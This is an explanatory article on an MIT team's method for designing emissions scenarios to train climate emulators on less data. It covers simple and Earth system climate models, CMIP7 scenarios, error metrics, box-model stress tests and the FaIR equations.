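# The MIT method for training climate emulators on less data

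## What climate emulators are and what the MIT team reported

A climate emulator is a statistical model, often a neural network, that reproduces the output of a physical climate model in seconds. To train one, researchers run the physical model on a few scenarios, each a time series of emissions, and fit the emulator to the relation between those emissions and the resulting temperatures. In November 2026, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, a team based mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a method for designing these scenarios. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* reports that an emulator trained on a single scenario the team designed predicted temperatures better than one trained on the six standard scenarios that emulator builders normally use.

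The team has seven members. Christopher Womack, the lead author, did the work as a doctoral student at MIT and has since moved to ETH Zurich. Noelle Selin, the senior author, directs MIT's Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy. The team posted a preprint in June 2026. The same study is the second chapter of Womack's thesis, *On the theory and optimal design of emulators for climate impact assessment* (2026), which he had submitted a few weeks earlier. The team published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (volume 123, issue 46) in November, and Zewe (2026) announced it on November 12 in the MIT News article *New research could lead to faster, trustworthy AI models for climate prediction*.

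The team tested the method only on two small climate models, which is a major limitation. The first is a set of equations that calculates only global mean temperature. With this model, training on one designed scenario worked better than training on the standard six. The second is a physical model of medium complexity, where training on one designed scenario cut the error by about 27 percent on a second tier of standard scenarios. Nobody has yet tried the method on a full-scale climate model. Womack says in *Taking climate emulators to the next level* that this is the next step.

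The designed scenarios are also deliberately unlike any future that anyone expects. Emissions swing up and down, and carbon dioxide emissions at times fall well below zero. "We don't care so much if the training scenarios are realistic," Womack told Zewe.

### Three sizes of physical model

An Earth system model (ESM) is a large system of partial differential equations for the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, coupled so that each part affects the others. Modellers divide the globe into grid cells, supply data on greenhouse gases and aerosols, and solve the equations step by step over simulated decades or centuries. The model then outputs temperature, rainfall, humidity, wind and many other variables for each cell.

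That takes a long time even on a supercomputer. Womack says a high-resolution ESM typically simulates 10 to 20 years per day on several thousand processor cores, so a 250-year run takes roughly two to four weeks. One run is not enough because the climate system is chaotic, and a minute change in the starting state produces a different sequence of warm and cold years. Modellers therefore run the same scenario several times, often five, from slightly different starting states and average the results to isolate the change caused by emissions. Womack estimates that one scenario takes several months or more, including set-up, output processing and restarts.

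The simple climate model (SCM) is at the other end of the range. It uses a few equations to turn emissions into one number per year, the global mean temperature. FaIR is a widely used SCM, and the MIT team wrote its own version of it. SCMs need so little computing that *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026), a single explainer article, ran the seven newest international scenarios through an 841-member FaIR ensemble, almost 6,000 runs in total. But SCMs give no regional detail, and a global mean is of little use to someone who has to decide how large a reservoir should be.

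Intermediate-complexity models fall between the two. They keep more of the physics than an SCM and save computing time mostly by reducing spatial detail. Despite its name, the MIT Earth System Model (MESM) used in this study is an intermediate-complexity model. It averages everything around each circle of latitude, so it can distinguish the tropics from the Arctic but gives Mumbai and Mexico City, both near 19° north, the same temperature.

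### What goes into an emulator and what comes out

All three of these are physical models, whose equations represent processes such as the ocean's uptake of heat. An emulator is a fitted function with no such equations. In the MIT study, its input is the history of emissions up to a given year, and its output is the temperature change for that year, given as one global number when it imitates the SCM and one number per latitude band when it imitates MESM. Other emulators use different inputs. Pattern scaling, the oldest technique, dates from around 1990 and is a linear regression of local climate on global mean temperature. Several large emulation projects are still based on it.

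The word "emulator" causes some confusion because many climate scientists also use it for FaIR, as Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) do in a figure caption in *Guest post*. Womack and colleagues use it only for statistical models. Their result only makes sense on that reading, because in half of their experiments the emulator imitates FaIR.

The SCM already runs almost instantly, so there is no need to emulate it for its own sake. The team uses it as a test bed because they can run it thousands of times while adjusting a scenario, which would be infeasible with an ESM, and can check every prediction against the SCM's own output. The practical benefit would come from emulating an ESM, where the emulator replaces months of computing.

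People want to compare far more futures than modelling centres can simulate. In another chapter of the thesis, for example, Womack couples a different emulator to an economic model to map heat stress. In that analysis, pathways that overshoot a temperature target and then come back down cause substantially more cumulative heat stress than pathways that level off, even when both end the century at a similar temperature. This comparison requires many scenarios with regional detail.

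A forcing agent is an emitted substance that warms or cools the climate. The MIT team's SCM handles five: carbon dioxide, methane, nitrous oxide, sulfur and black carbon (soot). The first three are greenhouse gases, and they accumulate. Methane stays in the air for about a decade and nitrous oxide for about a century, while a sizeable share of this year's carbon dioxide will still be there in several hundred years. The warming from carbon dioxide therefore depends roughly on the total emitted so far.

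Sulfur and black carbon, by contrast, form aerosols, fine particles that rain washes out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. Sulfur particles cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, while black carbon warms it by absorbing sunlight, and both effects depend mainly on current emissions. If all emissions of carbon dioxide and sulfur stopped tomorrow, the cooling from sulfur would vanish almost at once, but most of the warming from carbon dioxide would remain. A useful emulator has to learn both behaviours separately, which is hard to do from the standard scenarios because emissions of all the agents largely rise and fall together.

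### A different kind of AI climate model

"AI climate model" can also mean a program that steps the atmosphere forward in time, such as ACE2 from the Allen Institute for AI. ACE2 takes in the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predicts the state a few hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input, repeating the process for simulated years. Its output looks like weather, including storms. Samudra does something similar for the ocean. The MIT emulator instead predicts temperature directly from an emissions history, without simulating weather.

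The two kinds also fail in different ways. Gavin (2026), in *AI and climate modeling update*, reviews time-stepping emulators for RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, and does not count any of them as real climate models yet because they have no sensitivity to carbon dioxide. AIMIP, a benchmarking project, has found that they do well at the short forecasts they were built for, but their responses to a uniform rise in ocean temperature are "very diverse and mostly unreliable". Womack leaves them out of the thesis because many become unstable over climatic timescales.

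The MIT team tested only emulators that map emissions to temperature, so its result applies to those. The idea might carry over to other emulators. Gavin mentions results from a workshop in Seattle suggesting that training atmospheric emulators on jagged, near-random ocean temperatures, even though these are physically unrealistic, may teach them to separate causes from correlations. This resembles what the MIT team did with emissions, but much of the workshop's material is still unpublished.

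### The six standard scenarios

For four decades, modelling centres around the world have run the same experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) so that researchers can compare the results. Dingley and colleagues expect more than 30 centres to take part in the seventh phase, CMIP7, which is now under way. Every centre runs a basic set of experiments called the DECK, including one that abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide. Specialist groups also propose their own experiments. One of these groups, ScenarioMIP, designs scenarios of plausible futures, and its current set is called ScenarioMIP-CMIP7. Each scenario starts as a storyline about policy and technology. Economic models of energy and land use turn the storyline into emissions up to 2100, and simple rules extend those emissions as far as 2500.

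The MIT team trained its baseline emulator, which it used for comparison, on the six scenarios that the draft protocol marked as Priority 1. The two with "ext" in their labels extend to 2500. "Overshoot" means that temperature passes a target for a while and then comes back down.

| Label in the MIT study | Final name | Storyline | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-ext | High | Emissions as high as plausible, with current climate policies rolled back | 3.3°C |
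| M | Medium | Policies stay frozen as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C |
| ML | Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then a decline to net-zero carbon dioxide by 2100 | 2.3°C |
| L | Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 1.8°C |
| VLLO-ext | Very Low | About 1.5°C by 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | 1.6°C |
| VLHO | Low-to-Negative | Slower cuts and a higher overshoot of 1.5°C, then net removal of greenhouse gases | 1.7°C |

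The final names are the ones CMIP now uses. The temperatures are the medians from Hausfather's FaIR runs, relative to 1850–1900. They describe the finished scenarios, so they are only a guide to the drafts that the MIT team used. The final protocol, *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), was published in April and adds a seventh scenario, High-to-Low, which came too late for the MIT study. In that scenario, emissions stay high until mid-century and then fall to net zero by 2100.

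Van Vuuren and colleagues list three purposes for these scenarios: answering questions in climate science, supplying data to other research communities, and supporting policy. These purposes require plausible, internally consistent futures. The scenarios were not designed to train emulators, and the set is small because centres lack the resources to run more.

Emulator builders use such scenarios because the runs already exist. Zewe puts the usual training set at six to eight realistic scenarios, each of which someone has to run through a full ESM, and a builder who can download that output from CMIP has no reason to repeat the runs. This describes the previous phase, CMIP6, better than the current one. When the CMIP7 emissions data came out on 1 September 2026, Hausfather wrote that modelling groups were just starting the full simulations. Womack chose Priority 1 as the baseline because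 every centre is expected to produce it, so a typical builder will have it. The team didn't need ESM output for the study itself. They ran the six emissions curves through their own SCM and through MESM, and trained the baseline emulator on the results.

Training emulators only on existing runs leaves them weakest in the scenarios where people would most like to use them. Van Vuuren and colleagues would like emulators to fill in the scenarios that centres have no time to simulate, but they call futures in which temperature peaks and then declines an open problem for emulators, because so few ESM runs cover them.

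### Measuring the error

To compare emulators the team needs a score, and it uses the normalized root mean squared error, or NRMSE. The root mean squared error part works like this: take the emulator's miss in each year, square it, average the squares over all years, and take the square root. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. An emulator that is off by 0.1°C in half of the years and by 0.3°C in the other half scores 0.22°C, slightly worse than the plain average of 0.2°C. The normalization then divides by the largest temperature change in the scenario:

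$$
\mathrm{NRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\hat{y}_t - y_t\right)^2}}{\max_t |y_t|}
$$

Here $y_t$ is the temperature change that the physical model gives for year $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ is the emulator's prediction, and $n$ is the number of years.

An error of 0.2°C is thus 5 percent in a scenario that peaks at 4°C and 13 percent in one that peaks at 1.5°C. Without the division, the hottest scenarios would dominate the score because errors in degrees tend to be largest there. But the division also makes the score harsh on scenarios with little temperature change. In a run with aerosols alone, whose temperature never moves more than 0.5°C from the starting point, the same 0.2°C error counts as 40 percent.

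Most of the team's results are relative changes in this score. A "40 percent improvement" means that NRMSE falls by 40 percent of its former value, say from 0.05 to 0.03. In the scenario that peaks at 4°C, that reduces the typical error from 0.2°C to 0.12°C. A fall from 0.005 to 0.003 would also be a 40 percent improvement but would hardly matter for planning a sea wall, so the percentages need to be read alongside the absolute errors. An emulator can improve by at most 100 percent, which would mean it makes no errors, but it can get worse without limit, and one of the team's emulators is several hundred percent worse than the baseline.

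The NRMSE measures an emulator's error relative to the physical model, not the observed climate. An emulator of MESM with an NRMSE of zero would therefore reproduce all of MESM's errors.

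## Finding out whether the training scenarios are the problem

An emulator that does badly on a new scenario may have a poor design, noisy training data or uninformative training scenarios. Changing the design takes programming, reducing the noise takes more runs of the same scenarios, and adding information takes runs of different scenarios. The MIT method only supplies different scenarios, so it is worth checking first whether the current ones are the problem.

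Changing one thing at a time can show whether the training scenarios are the problem. If switching to another type of emulator with the same data sharply reduces the error, the old design was at fault. If averaging over more runs with the same emulator and scenarios keeps reducing the error, noise was at fault. If training the same emulator on a different scenario with the same noise level reduces the error, the old scenario was uninformative. Womack makes this last comparison between the baseline and optimized emulators, which have the same design and training settings and differ only in their scenarios.

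A low error on the training scenarios is very weak evidence that they are adequate, because an emulator can fit them for the wrong reasons. Plausible scenarios make this easy because their different emissions change together and often grow steadily.

### Emissions that move together

A coal plant emits carbon dioxide, sulfur and soot, and a policy that closes the plant cuts all three. In scenarios built from storylines about energy policy, these emissions therefore tend to rise and fall together.

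In a made-up case, carbon dioxide and sulfur always change in the same proportion. Whenever carbon dioxide adds 1.0°C of warming, sulfur takes away 0.3°C, and the physical model gives 0.7°C. An emulator could fit this perfectly by assigning +1.0°C to carbon dioxide and −0.3°C to sulfur, but a second emulator could fit it just as well by assigning +0.7°C to carbon dioxide and nothing to sulfur. More data of the same kind would fit both equally well. But if power plants install sulfur filters and keep burning coal, the right answer is 1.0°C, and the second emulator still predicts 0.7°C.

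Womack gives a regional example with pattern scaling, the regression on global mean temperature. An emulator trained on the historical period makes errors over India and Southeast Asia when it predicts 2050 in a CMIP6 scenario, because the training data lack the aerosols that matter there.

The obvious remedy is to run the Earth system model once for each forcing agent alone. Womack sees two drawbacks: each extra run takes a lot of computing time, and the separate effects may not add up to the combined effect.

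### Steady growth and the single timescale

The climate responds at several speeds. Land warms within a few years of a change in the energy balance, while the deep ocean takes centuries. Giani, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Origin and Limits of Invariant Warming Patterns in Climate Models*, explain why steadily growing emissions do not reveal these speeds. They start from the energy balance of one region, which in its simplest form is

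$$
C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = R(t) + \lambda T
$$

Here $T$ is the region's warming and $C$ its heat capacity. $R(t)$ is the radiative forcing, the extra energy that emissions trap, in watts per square metre. The feedback parameter $\lambda$ is negative and measures how much more heat the region loses as it warms. Under constant forcing, the region closes about 63 percent of the gap to its final temperature in a time $\tau = -C/\lambda$. Giani and colleagues use three regions of equal area, with $\tau$ equal to 1.5 years for land, 9.5 years for low-latitude ocean and 280 years for high-latitude ocean.

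Now let the forcing grow exponentially, $R(t) = R_0 e^{t/\tau_0}$. The solution is

$$
T(t) = \frac{R_0}{C/\tau_0 - \lambda}\; e^{t/\tau_0}
$$

The exponent contains only $\tau_0$, the timescale of the forcing. With $\tau_0$ = 50 years, warming grows exponentially at the same rate in all three regions and differs only by a constant factor. A run like this gives one number per region, $C/\tau_0 - \lambda$, which is not enough to determine both $C$ and $\lambda$.

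The high-latitude ocean shows how large the error can be. Its $\lambda$ is −0.67 and its $C$ is about 188 (in watt-years per square metre per degree), so $C/50 - \lambda$ is about 4.4. An imaginary region with no heat capacity and a $\lambda$ of −4.4 would produce the same curve, so an emulator could learn that region instead with no training error. If carbon dioxide doubled overnight, a forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, the real region would warm by about 3.3°C over 250 years and by 5.5°C in the end. The emulator would predict 0.8°C of warming immediately and none after that.

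Full climate models behave roughly like this. Giani and colleagues averaged results across the CMIP6 models for the lowest and highest CMIP6 scenarios. Over land, the tropical ocean and the Southern Ocean, the ratio of local to global warming stayed close to the same constant in both scenarios. But after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, the ratio in the Southern Ocean kept changing for the whole run. The Arctic did not fit the theory in any of the three experiments. It warmed by three to four times the global average and its ratio drifted over time, which Giani and colleagues attribute to nonlinear feedbacks such as the loss of reflective sea ice.

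Pattern scaling assumes this constant ratio, which is why such a simple technique has lasted so long. Giani and colleagues suggest this may also be why nonlinear emulators have improved on it so little. If training and testing both use scenarios of steady growth, a crude emulator can score almost as well as a good one.

The difference appears when emissions peak and fall. In the three-region model, an overshoot scenario passes 2°C of global warming twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. The high-latitude ocean has warmed by 0.5°C the first time and by 1.5°C the second time, because it warms with a delay. Pattern scaling gives 0.8°C both times.

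This argument applies only partly to the six standard scenarios. Only High and Medium come close to steady growth over this century, while in the others emissions turn down at some point. Emulator builders also have one run that separates the timescales, the DECK's abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, but it covers no other agent. Plausible emissions can also be adequate training data for some agents. In Womack's tests with sulfur alone, the baseline emulator's error was already very small.

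### Putting a number on uninformative data

In a linear system it is possible to calculate how uninformative a scenario is. Womack works through such a case in an appendix to the thesis. Regional temperatures develop from year to year according to

$$
T_{n+1} = N\,T_n + u_n
$$

where $T_n$ is the list of temperatures in year $n$, $u_n$ is the known forcing, and $N$ is a fixed matrix that turns one year's temperatures into the next year's. Emulating this system means estimating $N$. To do so, put the temperatures of all years side by side in a matrix, subtract the forcing, and solve by least squares:

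$$
\tilde N = \left[T_{n+1} - u_n\right] T_n^{\dagger}
$$

The symbol † stands for the pseudoinverse, the matrix operation that finds the estimate with the smallest squared error. If the temperatures contain noise $\varepsilon$, the error of the estimate has an approximate upper limit:

$$
\frac{\lVert \tilde N - N\rVert}{\lVert N\rVert} \;\lesssim\; \kappa(T_n)\,\frac{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert}{\lVert T_n\rVert}
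$$

The relative error in $N$ is thus at most about $\kappa$ times the relative noise. Here $\kappa$ is the condition number of the data, the ratio of how much they vary in their most variable direction to how much they vary in their least variable one. Its best possible value is 1.

Two inputs are enough to see how it works. Scale both to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and call their correlation $r$. Their sum then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2+2r}$ and their difference one of $\sqrt{2-2r}$. The condition number is the ratio of the two:

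$$
\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1+r}{1-r}}
$$

| Correlation r | Condition number | Possible error from 1% noise | Runs needed to offset the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 4.4% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 14% | 199 |
| 0.999 | 45 | 45% | 1,999 |

At a correlation of 0.99, the sum of the inputs varies 14 times as much as their difference. An emulator can therefore learn the combined effect of the two inputs well and still be very inaccurate about the effect of each one alone. The percentages are upper limits on the error.

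The last column assumes that a modeller averages over repeated runs of the same scenario. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting it by a factor of 14 takes about 200 runs. A scenario in which the two inputs vary independently would give the same precision in one run.

The formula applies to both faults of plausible scenarios. If the inputs are emissions of carbon dioxide and sulfur, $r$ is high because the two move together. If the inputs are the temperatures of two regions, $r$ is high because steady growth in forcing warms both at the same rate. Under exactly exponential forcing, $r$ is 1 and the condition number is infinite. Nearly constant forcing is almost as bad, because after a while each year is nearly the same as the one before.

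For a linear system, a good training scenario has forcing that makes $\kappa$ as small as possible. Womack does not apply this rule to the climate models because they have no fixed matrix $N$ to estimate. In the SCM, for example, carbon sinks weaken as they fill up and as the planet warms, so the effect of a tonne of carbon dioxide depends on earlier emissions and warming. Data that are well conditioned near 1°C of warming may therefore be of little use for 4°C.

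The rule also limits the wrong error, because the condition number limits error in the parameters, whereas users care about error in predicted temperatures. Parameter errors vary in how much they affect predictions for the scenarios of interest, from hardly at all to enough to make them useless. The MIT team therefore replaced the condition number with the emulator's error on the target scenarios, which an algorithm reduces step by step.

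### Stress tests on box models

In January 2026 the journal *Earth System Dynamics* published a study that varies the emulator, the training scenario and the noise separately. Womack, Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical framework to understand sources of error in Earth System Model emulation*, used very small models whose correct answers are easy to compute. The main one has three boxes, for land, low-latitude ocean and high-latitude ocean, which exchange heat. The team ran it for 250 years under four kinds of forcing:

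- Abrupt: a sudden jump equal to a doubling of carbon dioxide
- High Emissions: exponential growth to 8.5 watts per square metre
- Plateau: a rise that levels off
- Overshoot: a rise to 4 watts per square metre in year 200, followed by a rapid fall

They compared six types of emulator. Pattern scaling uses only the current global temperature. Three others use a response function, the curve of warming after a short pulse of forcing, and add up the contributions of all past years. Deconvolution calculates this curve directly from a finished run. Modal fitting assumes the curve is a sum of decaying exponentials and fits their rates. The fluctuation dissipation method obtains the curve from pairs of runs with and without a small disturbance, so it needs its own experiments. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) estimates the year-to-year matrix $N$ as in the linear example above, and extended DMD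 adds nonlinear terms.

The team trained each emulator on one scenario and tested it on the other three. The table gives the lowest and highest error in percent for the three-box model without noise. These scores are errors divided by the mean temperature change instead of the largest one, so they are higher than the NRMSE defined earlier would be.

| Emulator | Trained on Abrupt | Trained on High Emissions | Trained on Plateau | Trained on Overshoot |
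|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern scaling | 31–50 | 19–30 | 16–23 | 13–23 |
| Deconvolution | 1.6–3.6 | 10–16 | 0.7–7.8 | 0.7–9.3 |
| Modal fitting | 0.9–1.3 | 13–26 | 2.0–5.2 | 1.0–4.7 |
| DMD | 0.9–1.8 | 1.6–5.8 | 0.3–1.6 | 0.3–2.7 |

Pattern scaling has a design problem. Its error never drops below 13 percent, whatever the training scenario, while other emulators get below 1 percent with the same data. Womack derives two errors that no amount of this training can remove. When the forcing levels off, pattern scaling settles on the wrong final pattern. When the forcing changes faster than it did in training, pattern scaling lags behind or runs ahead of the real response, because it has no memory of past forcing. Yet it does very well if both training and testing use High Emissions.

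High Emissions is a poor training scenario for the other three emulators. Modal fitting is the clearest case. It predicts High Emissions with an error of 1.3 percent when trained on Abrupt, but predicts Abrupt with an error of 26 percent when trained on High Emissions. The design is the same in both cases and there is no noise, so only the scenario can explain the difference. Land responds within a few years and the ocean over centuries. The sudden jump in Abrupt separates these timescales, whereas the exponential growth in High Emissions merges them into one.

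Deconvolution also has trouble predicting Abrupt after training on Plateau or Overshoot, with errors of 7.8 and 9.3 percent. The Plateau and Overshoot forcings contain almost no rapid variation. To recover the response at each frequency, deconvolution in effect divides the temperature signal by the forcing signal, so the result becomes unstable at frequencies where the forcing is close to zero. This is the same condition number problem as before, and it suggests that a good training scenario should vary at many frequencies.

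Abrupt is the best training scenario for modal fitting and the worst for pattern scaling, so how informative a scenario is depends partly on the emulator. This matters for the MIT method because it tailors a scenario to one emulator design.

In a second model, with one box for the atmosphere and one for the ocean, the team gave the emulators data from only the atmosphere. Whichever scenario DMD was trained on, its error was at least 12 percent on at least one test scenario, whereas in the three-box model it never exceeded 5.8 percent. Deconvolution trained on Abrupt had errors between 0.7 and 1.6 percent. Changing the emulator therefore helps here more than changing the training scenario, which doesn't solve the problem because DMD assumes that its data include every variable that matters.

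The team then added noise to the three-box model, with a strength of 0.117°C taken from control runs of three ESMs, and averaged over 40 runs. DMD's median error over all pairings rose from 1.4 to 22.6 percent, while modal fitting's rose from 2.5 to 2.6 percent and pattern scaling's stayed at 23.3 percent. When the team used more runs, DMD's error fell steadily, as expected if noise caused it, but pattern scaling's error did not change.

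None of the six emulators handled the last test system well. The system is chaotic and its response to forcing is weakly nonlinear, and median errors were 7 to 32 percent even with 4,000 runs. The clean results above therefore come from linear models and may not carry over fully to an ESM. The box models also have a single forcing instead of separate agents, so their results support the argument about timescales but do not test the one about correlated emissions.

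### Noise in full climate models

Noise in an ESM comes mostly from internal variability, the natural fluctuations that occur without any change in emissions. Some last a season and others several decades. *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators* (Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this noise affects the comparison between simple and complex emulators.

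Lütjens and colleagues started with ClimateBench, a standard test in which emulators train on several scenarios and then predict the years 2080–2100 of a middle-of-the-road one. The correct answers are averages over three runs of one ESM. The best emulator on this test had been ClimaX, a neural network with 108 million parameters. They tested linear pattern scaling, which has about 28,000 parameters. It predicts global temperature from cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, then scales the result to each grid cell.

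Pattern scaling had lower regional error than ClimaX for temperature (0.079 against 0.085), rainfall (1.87 against 2.19) and heavy rainfall (2.25 against 2.68). ClimaX was better only for the difference between day and night temperatures. The rainfall result was surprising because rainfall is known to respond nonlinearly, which should favor a neural network like ClimaX.

To test whether noise was the reason, the team used another ESM, which had 50 runs per scenario. They trained pattern scaling and a smaller neural network on averages of 1 to 50 runs, and tested both against the average of all 50. For each number of runs, they made 20 random selections and trained the network 20 times on each selection, from different starting weights.

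For rainfall, pattern scaling was more accurate than the network with three runs, the two were about equal at around six, and the network was more accurate beyond that. With all 50 runs, the network's regional error was 0.0748 millimetres per day, about 5 percent lower than pattern scaling's 0.0785. For temperature, pattern scaling was more accurate at every number of runs. With all 50, its regional error was 0.099°C, compared with 0.135°C for the network.

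The explanation is a trade-off between two kinds of error. A neural network is flexible enough to fit slow natural fluctuations as if they were effects of emissions. A straight line is too rigid to fit those fluctuations, but also too rigid to fit a real curve. The network has the larger error when there are few runs, and the line does when there are many. The team reproduced this switch in an artificial dataset, where the usual safeguards against overfitting did not prevent it. Most ESMs have only one to ten runs per scenario, so comparisons of rainfall emulators can easily rank them wrongly.

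Noise therefore explains much of the rainfall result, but it cannot fully explain the temperature result. The network still did worse than pattern scaling when averaging 50 runs had removed most of the noise, even though it received data on methane, sulfur and black carbon as well as carbon dioxide, while pattern scaling received only carbon dioxide. Pattern scaling did well on this test, which is possible only if the other agents matter little or vary with carbon dioxide. It clearly lost to ClimaX on only one variable, the difference between day and night temperatures, which aerosols strongly affect.

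Lütjens and colleagues suggest adding experiments with a single agent and scenarios outside the training range, so that the inputs are less correlated and the test covers extrapolation. More runs of the same scenarios would not show which emulator has learned each agent's separate effect.

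## Building the simple climate model and the emulator

The MIT method finds a good training scenario by trying one, measuring how well the resulting emulator predicts, and adjusting the scenario. It needs two programs: a simple climate model (SCM) to produce the temperatures and an emulator to learn from them. In the team's examples, the search makes 1,000 adjustments and trains a new emulator for each, so both programs have to be fast. They also have to be differentiable, which rules out most existing climate models.

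### From emissions to temperature

The simple climate model follows FaIR, which Leach, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) reduced to six equations in *FaIRv2.0.0*. Five of them come from a standard model in the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The sixth lets the lifetime of each gas depend on the state of the climate.

Carbon dioxide comes first. The model splits each year's emissions $E$ among four reservoirs, which drain at different speeds:

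$$
\frac{dR_i}{dt} = a_i\,E(t) - \frac{R_i}{\alpha\,\tau_i}, \qquad C = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{4} R_i
$$

Here $R_i$ is the extra carbon dioxide in reservoir $i$, $a_i$ is the fraction of emissions that enters it, and $\tau_i$ is its decay time. The concentration $C$ is the pre-industrial level $C_0$ plus the contents of all four reservoirs. All of this carbon dioxide is in the air. The reservoirs mathematically represent removal processes of different speeds, from quick uptake by plants to the slow weathering of rock, not physical stores such as the deep ocean.

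The factor $\alpha$ stretches all the decay times at once. In FaIR it is

$$
\alpha = g_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r_0 + r_u G_u + r_T T + r_a G_a}{g_1}\right)
$$

where $G_u$ is the carbon that land and ocean have absorbed so far, $T$ is the warming, and $G_a$ is the extra amount of the gas in the air. The other symbols are constants. For carbon dioxide, the MIT version uses the absorbed carbon and the warming. As either increases, $\alpha$ rises and carbon dioxide stays in the air longer.

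Womack does not list the MIT version's fractions and decay times, but the IPCC's older values show how the scheme works. The table tracks 40 billion tonnes (Gt) of carbon dioxide, about one year of current emissions, over a century.

| Share of emissions | Decay time | Left after 100 years, α = 1 | Left after 100 years, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | Practically infinite | 8.7 Gt | 8.7 Gt |
| 22% | 394 years | 7.0 Gt | 7.9 Gt |
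| 28% | 37 years | 0.7 Gt | 2.9 Gt |
| 28% | 4 years | 0 Gt | 0 Gt |
| Total | | 16.4 Gt | 19.5 Gt |

Doubling $\alpha$ leaves 19 percent more carbon dioxide in the air after a century. Most of the difference comes from the reservoir with a decay time of 37 years. After a century, the fastest reservoir is empty and the slowest has barely drained, whether or not $\alpha$ is doubled.

Methane and nitrous oxide need only one reservoir each. Methane's lifetime varies with temperature and the amount of methane in the air, while nitrous oxide's is constant.

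Next, FaIR converts concentrations into radiative forcing. Carbon dioxide's forcing grows roughly with the logarithm of its concentration, so going from 300 to 600 parts per million (ppm) adds about as much forcing as going from 600 to 1,200. For methane and nitrous oxide, FaIR uses the square root of the concentration instead.

Sulfur and black carbon leave the air so quickly that the model does not track them in reservoirs. It calculates their forcing each year directly from that year's emissions, including both the sunlight they reflect or absorb and their effect on clouds. In FaIR, the cloud effect of sulfur is logarithmic, so each additional tonne cools less than the one before.

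Three boxes then turn the total forcing $F$ into warming:

$$
\frac{dS_j}{dt} = \frac{q_j F - S_j}{d_j}, \qquad T = S_1 + S_2 + S_3
$$

Each box contributes $S_j$ degrees to the global temperature. Under constant forcing, its contribution approaches $q_j F$ with a response time of $d_j$ years. The boxes represent the fast and slow parts of one global response, whereas the boxes in Womack's earlier stress tests stand for regions.

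For example, the boxes could have response times of 1, 8 and 350 years and $q$ values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4°C per watt per square metre, which are round numbers close to FaIR's. A sudden forcing of 3.7 watts per square metre, equal to that from a doubling of carbon dioxide, then gives 1.6°C of warming after 10 years, 2.2°C after 100 years and 3.3°C in the end. The slowest box supplies almost all of the further warming after the first few decades.

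### What the model leaves out

Womack left volcanic eruptions, changes in the sun, and minor greenhouse gases such as CFCs and HFCs out of the SCM to focus on the main drivers of future warming and keep the number of parameters manageable. The SCM also lacks organic carbon, another aerosol that FaIR includes.

The omitted factors matter in the real climate. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report estimates the forcing from CFCs and related gases at about a fifth of that from carbon dioxide. A large eruption can cool the planet by a few tenths of a degree for a year or two. The SCM's temperatures are therefore incomplete projections, even for the standard scenarios.

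This matters much less for the comparison between emulators, because the training data and the correct answers both come from the SCM, so a missing gas is missing from both. It becomes a problem when someone wants to emulate an ESM. Historical ESM runs usually include eruptions, and an emulator that receives only emissions cannot account for the cooling they cause.

The SCM also has no natural variability. It gives the same temperatures every time it runs a scenario, so its training data contain none of the noise that made DMD so inaccurate in the box models. Tests on the SCM can therefore show that a scenario is informative when the data are clean, but not how many repeated runs it would need in a noisy model.

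The SCM assumes that sulfur enters the lower atmosphere, but some geoengineering proposals would inject it into the stratosphere, where it lasts much longer. To get the same cooling from the SCM, Womack and colleagues had to use far more sulfur than the proposals specify. They treat the result as a stress test with extreme aerosol forcing, not as a realistic intervention.

### Why both programs must be differentiable

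A program is differentiable if one can compute how much its output changes when any of its inputs changes slightly. Here the inputs are the training emissions, and the output of interest is the emulator's error on the target scenarios it should learn to predict. A 600-year scenario with five agents contains 3,000 yearly values, and the algorithm must compute how much a small increase in each value would raise or lower the error. These 3,000 sensitivities form the gradient.

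One way to estimate a gradient is to change one value slightly, rerun the SCM, train a new emulator and measure its error, then repeat this for each remaining value. This brute-force approach would require 3,000 trainings for a single adjustment of the scenario and three million for 1,000 adjustments.

Automatic differentiation computes the whole gradient with one forward run and one backward pass. The software records every arithmetic operation as the program runs, then works backwards from the error, using the chain rule to multiply the derivatives of the individual steps. The result is exact apart from rounding, whereas brute force gives an approximation.

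A short piece of the climate model can serve as an example. Suppose the concentration of carbon dioxide is 420 ppm. Three derivatives lead from emissions to temperature:

- One extra Gt of carbon dioxide raises the concentration by about 0.13 ppm.
- One extra ppm adds about 0.013 watts per square metre of forcing.
- One extra watt per square metre, sustained for ten years, adds about 0.43°C with the round numbers above.

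Their product is about 0.0007°C per Gt, if none of the extra carbon dioxide leaves the air. The full calculation works the same way but has far more steps, because it also includes the feedback factor, the decay of each reservoir and the training of the emulator.

The SCM has to be part of this chain because the training emissions are the emulator's inputs and also determine, through the SCM's physics, the temperatures it learns to reproduce. Without derivatives of the SCM, the algorithm would adjust the emissions as if those temperatures stayed the same.

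The chain must also include the emulator's training. A neural network starts with random weights and improves them in many small steps, each of which depends on the training data. Automatic differentiation can go back through these steps and compute how slightly different emissions would have changed the final weights. This would not work for an emulator made of decision trees. A tiny change in the data usually either leaves a tree's predictions unchanged or makes them jump, so the derivative gives no useful direction.

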